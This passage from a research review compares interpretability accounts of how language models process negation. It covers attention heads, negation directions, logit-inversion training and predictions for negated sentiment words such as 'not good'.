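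The link with confidence is also unexplained. Yoon and colleagues found no evidence that the heads retrieve confident answers more strongly, which could make those answers harder to suppress. The selected heads' support for the original answer, measured without negation, was no stronger in cases that later failed. In Gemma 3-12B, it averaged 0.047 in failures and 0.084 in successes, a difference within the margin of error.

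Adaptive Logit Inversion Training builds on the finding that "not" corrects the model's logits too little. It enlarges this change until another answer scores higher than the original, by a margin that grows with the model's original confidence, and then trains the model to reproduce the enlarged changes. After training on one factual dataset, Gemma 3-12B changed its answer when the question was negated on 96.6% of that dataset's test questions, up from 58.1%, and on 85.0% of questions from the other five datasets, up from 46.9%. Its general ability hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers raised these rates about as much, but the model then relied on a few stock answers. The method's success does not prove that the small correction causes the repetition, since training that simply rewards a different answer also reduces repetition.

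### Two accounts of the same word

Yoon et al. and Zhou et al. both find that attention first combines "not" with the words it applies to, and that middle layers carry the result to the final position, where later MLP layers turn it into an answer. The locations are also similar in the one model family that both studied in detail. In Llama 3.1-8B, Zhou et al. found that attention near layer 14 mattered most for negation, and Yoon et al. found that their direction had the strongest effect at layer 13. Both studies also find promotion and suppression.

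The two studies disagree about what information reaches the final position. According to Zhou and colleagues, the middle layers supply content specific to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". Yoon and colleagues find a signal that is largely the same for every question, with the alternative selected in later layers. Both could be true, because an average cosine of 0.853 still allows part of the signal to differ between questions. Subtracting only the shared part failed to restore the original answer in about half the cases.

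The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Construction is easier for prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian", which names the class to avoid and is enough to suggest mammals or birds. "What is not the capital of Spain?" does not mention Madrid, so the model has to retrieve the answer it should reject. No familiar concept covers everything that is not the capital of Spain, but for questions like this it is enough to suppress the correct answer and give a stock alternative.

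The measures bias the results in the same directions. Zhou and colleagues inspected the words that attention outputs promote or lower most. This method cannot detect suppression that works by reducing attention. Yoon and colleagues measured the gap between two specific answers, which widens whenever the original answer falls. For their comparison prompts, Zhou and colleagues replaced "not" with "indeed", while Yoon and colleagues left the negator out. The earlier study also used base models, whereas the later one used instruction-tuned models.

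The two explanations of failure overlap, because a late head that still gives 17.2% of its attention to "Spain" after "not" is doing what Zhou and colleagues call a shortcut. Their gains from disabling all late attention were much larger than the effect of removing one source of information from five heads, so the shortcut may be spread over many more heads. Running both interventions on the same model and questions would show how much the explanations actually disagree.

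### What the accounts predict for "not good"

If a model may answer only "positive" or "negative", the accounts are hard to tell apart, because suppressing "positive" leaves "negative" as the only alternative. They differ once there are several answers on a scale. Suppose a model must give a one-word verdict on a film that a reviewer called "not good". These logits are invented:

| | "great" | "good" | "average" | "bad" | Answer |
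|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | "good" |
| Suppress "good" by 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | "great" |
| Suppress all praise by 4 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | "average" |
| Build "not good", adding 2 to "average" and 6 to "bad" | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | "bad" |

Suppressing "Madrid" is enough to answer the negated question about Spain, because any other city is correct. This can fail for words on a scale, where the closest competitor of "good" may be "great", which "not good" also rules out. A model that relies on suppression must therefore suppress all the words on one side of the scale, for example by moving the vector along the sentiment direction.

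The mechanism of Yoon and colleagues also predicts that the model will give one answer more often than others when a phrase is negated. If that answer is "average", the model should give it for "not good", "not terrible" and "not excellent". The model should also repeat its original answer more often for words it classifies with high confidence, so it might classify "not dreadful" as negative more often than "not dull". Construction allows a different result for each phrase, which is closer to the uneven human judgements that Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected.

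"Not bad" is a useful test case because its meaning depends on usage as well as logic. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) describes the exclamation "Not bad!" as an understatement of "Good!". Suppressing "bad" would not by itself lead a model to "good" rather than "average", but the model could store this meaning for the whole phrase.

### Tests closer to evaluative text

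In closely related experiments from October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to translate short sentences, including "He is not happy with the price", and computed a negation direction from 150 pairs of sentences with and without a negator. In the same four models that Yoon and colleagues analysed, subtracting this direction throughout the source sentence removed the negation from the translation while keeping the rest of the content in 88–95% of English test sentences. Random directions typically had no effect.

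The rate is much higher than the 48.6% for factual questions, but the intervention is stronger. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted two to six times the average difference at every word of the sentence, whereas the layer 24 figures above come from subtracting it once at the final token. Negation is also easier to reverse in translation. The model only has to drop the negation to turn "not happy" back into "happy", because "happy" is already in the sentence.

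The result shows that, at the layers tested, these models represent "not" in a form that an experimenter can remove while keeping the negated word. In the three models tested with a sparse autoencoder, removing a single autoencoder feature was enough to do this in 91–95% of English sentences. This fits a suggestion by Zhou and colleagues that the vector at Y may at first be roughly the sum of "not" and "Y", with the model computing the combined meaning later.

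In a few sentences, subtracting the direction did more than drop a word. The models had translated 44 negated Chinese sentences with an opposite or a negative prefix, such as "unwilling", instead of "not". The subtraction reversed the meaning of 68.2% of them, in one case changing "rarely" to "often". The direction can thus move a word to the other side of a scale. But Nguyen and colleagues did not measure sentiment, so they do not show how far along the scale a word like "happy" moves when the model reads "not".

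Moral judgements are another kind of evaluation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. The models endorsed the action despite the negator, just as a model still answers "Madrid" when the question about Spain is negated. But endorsing an action is a yes-or-no choice, so these figures cannot show whether a model would rate "not good" as "average" or "bad".
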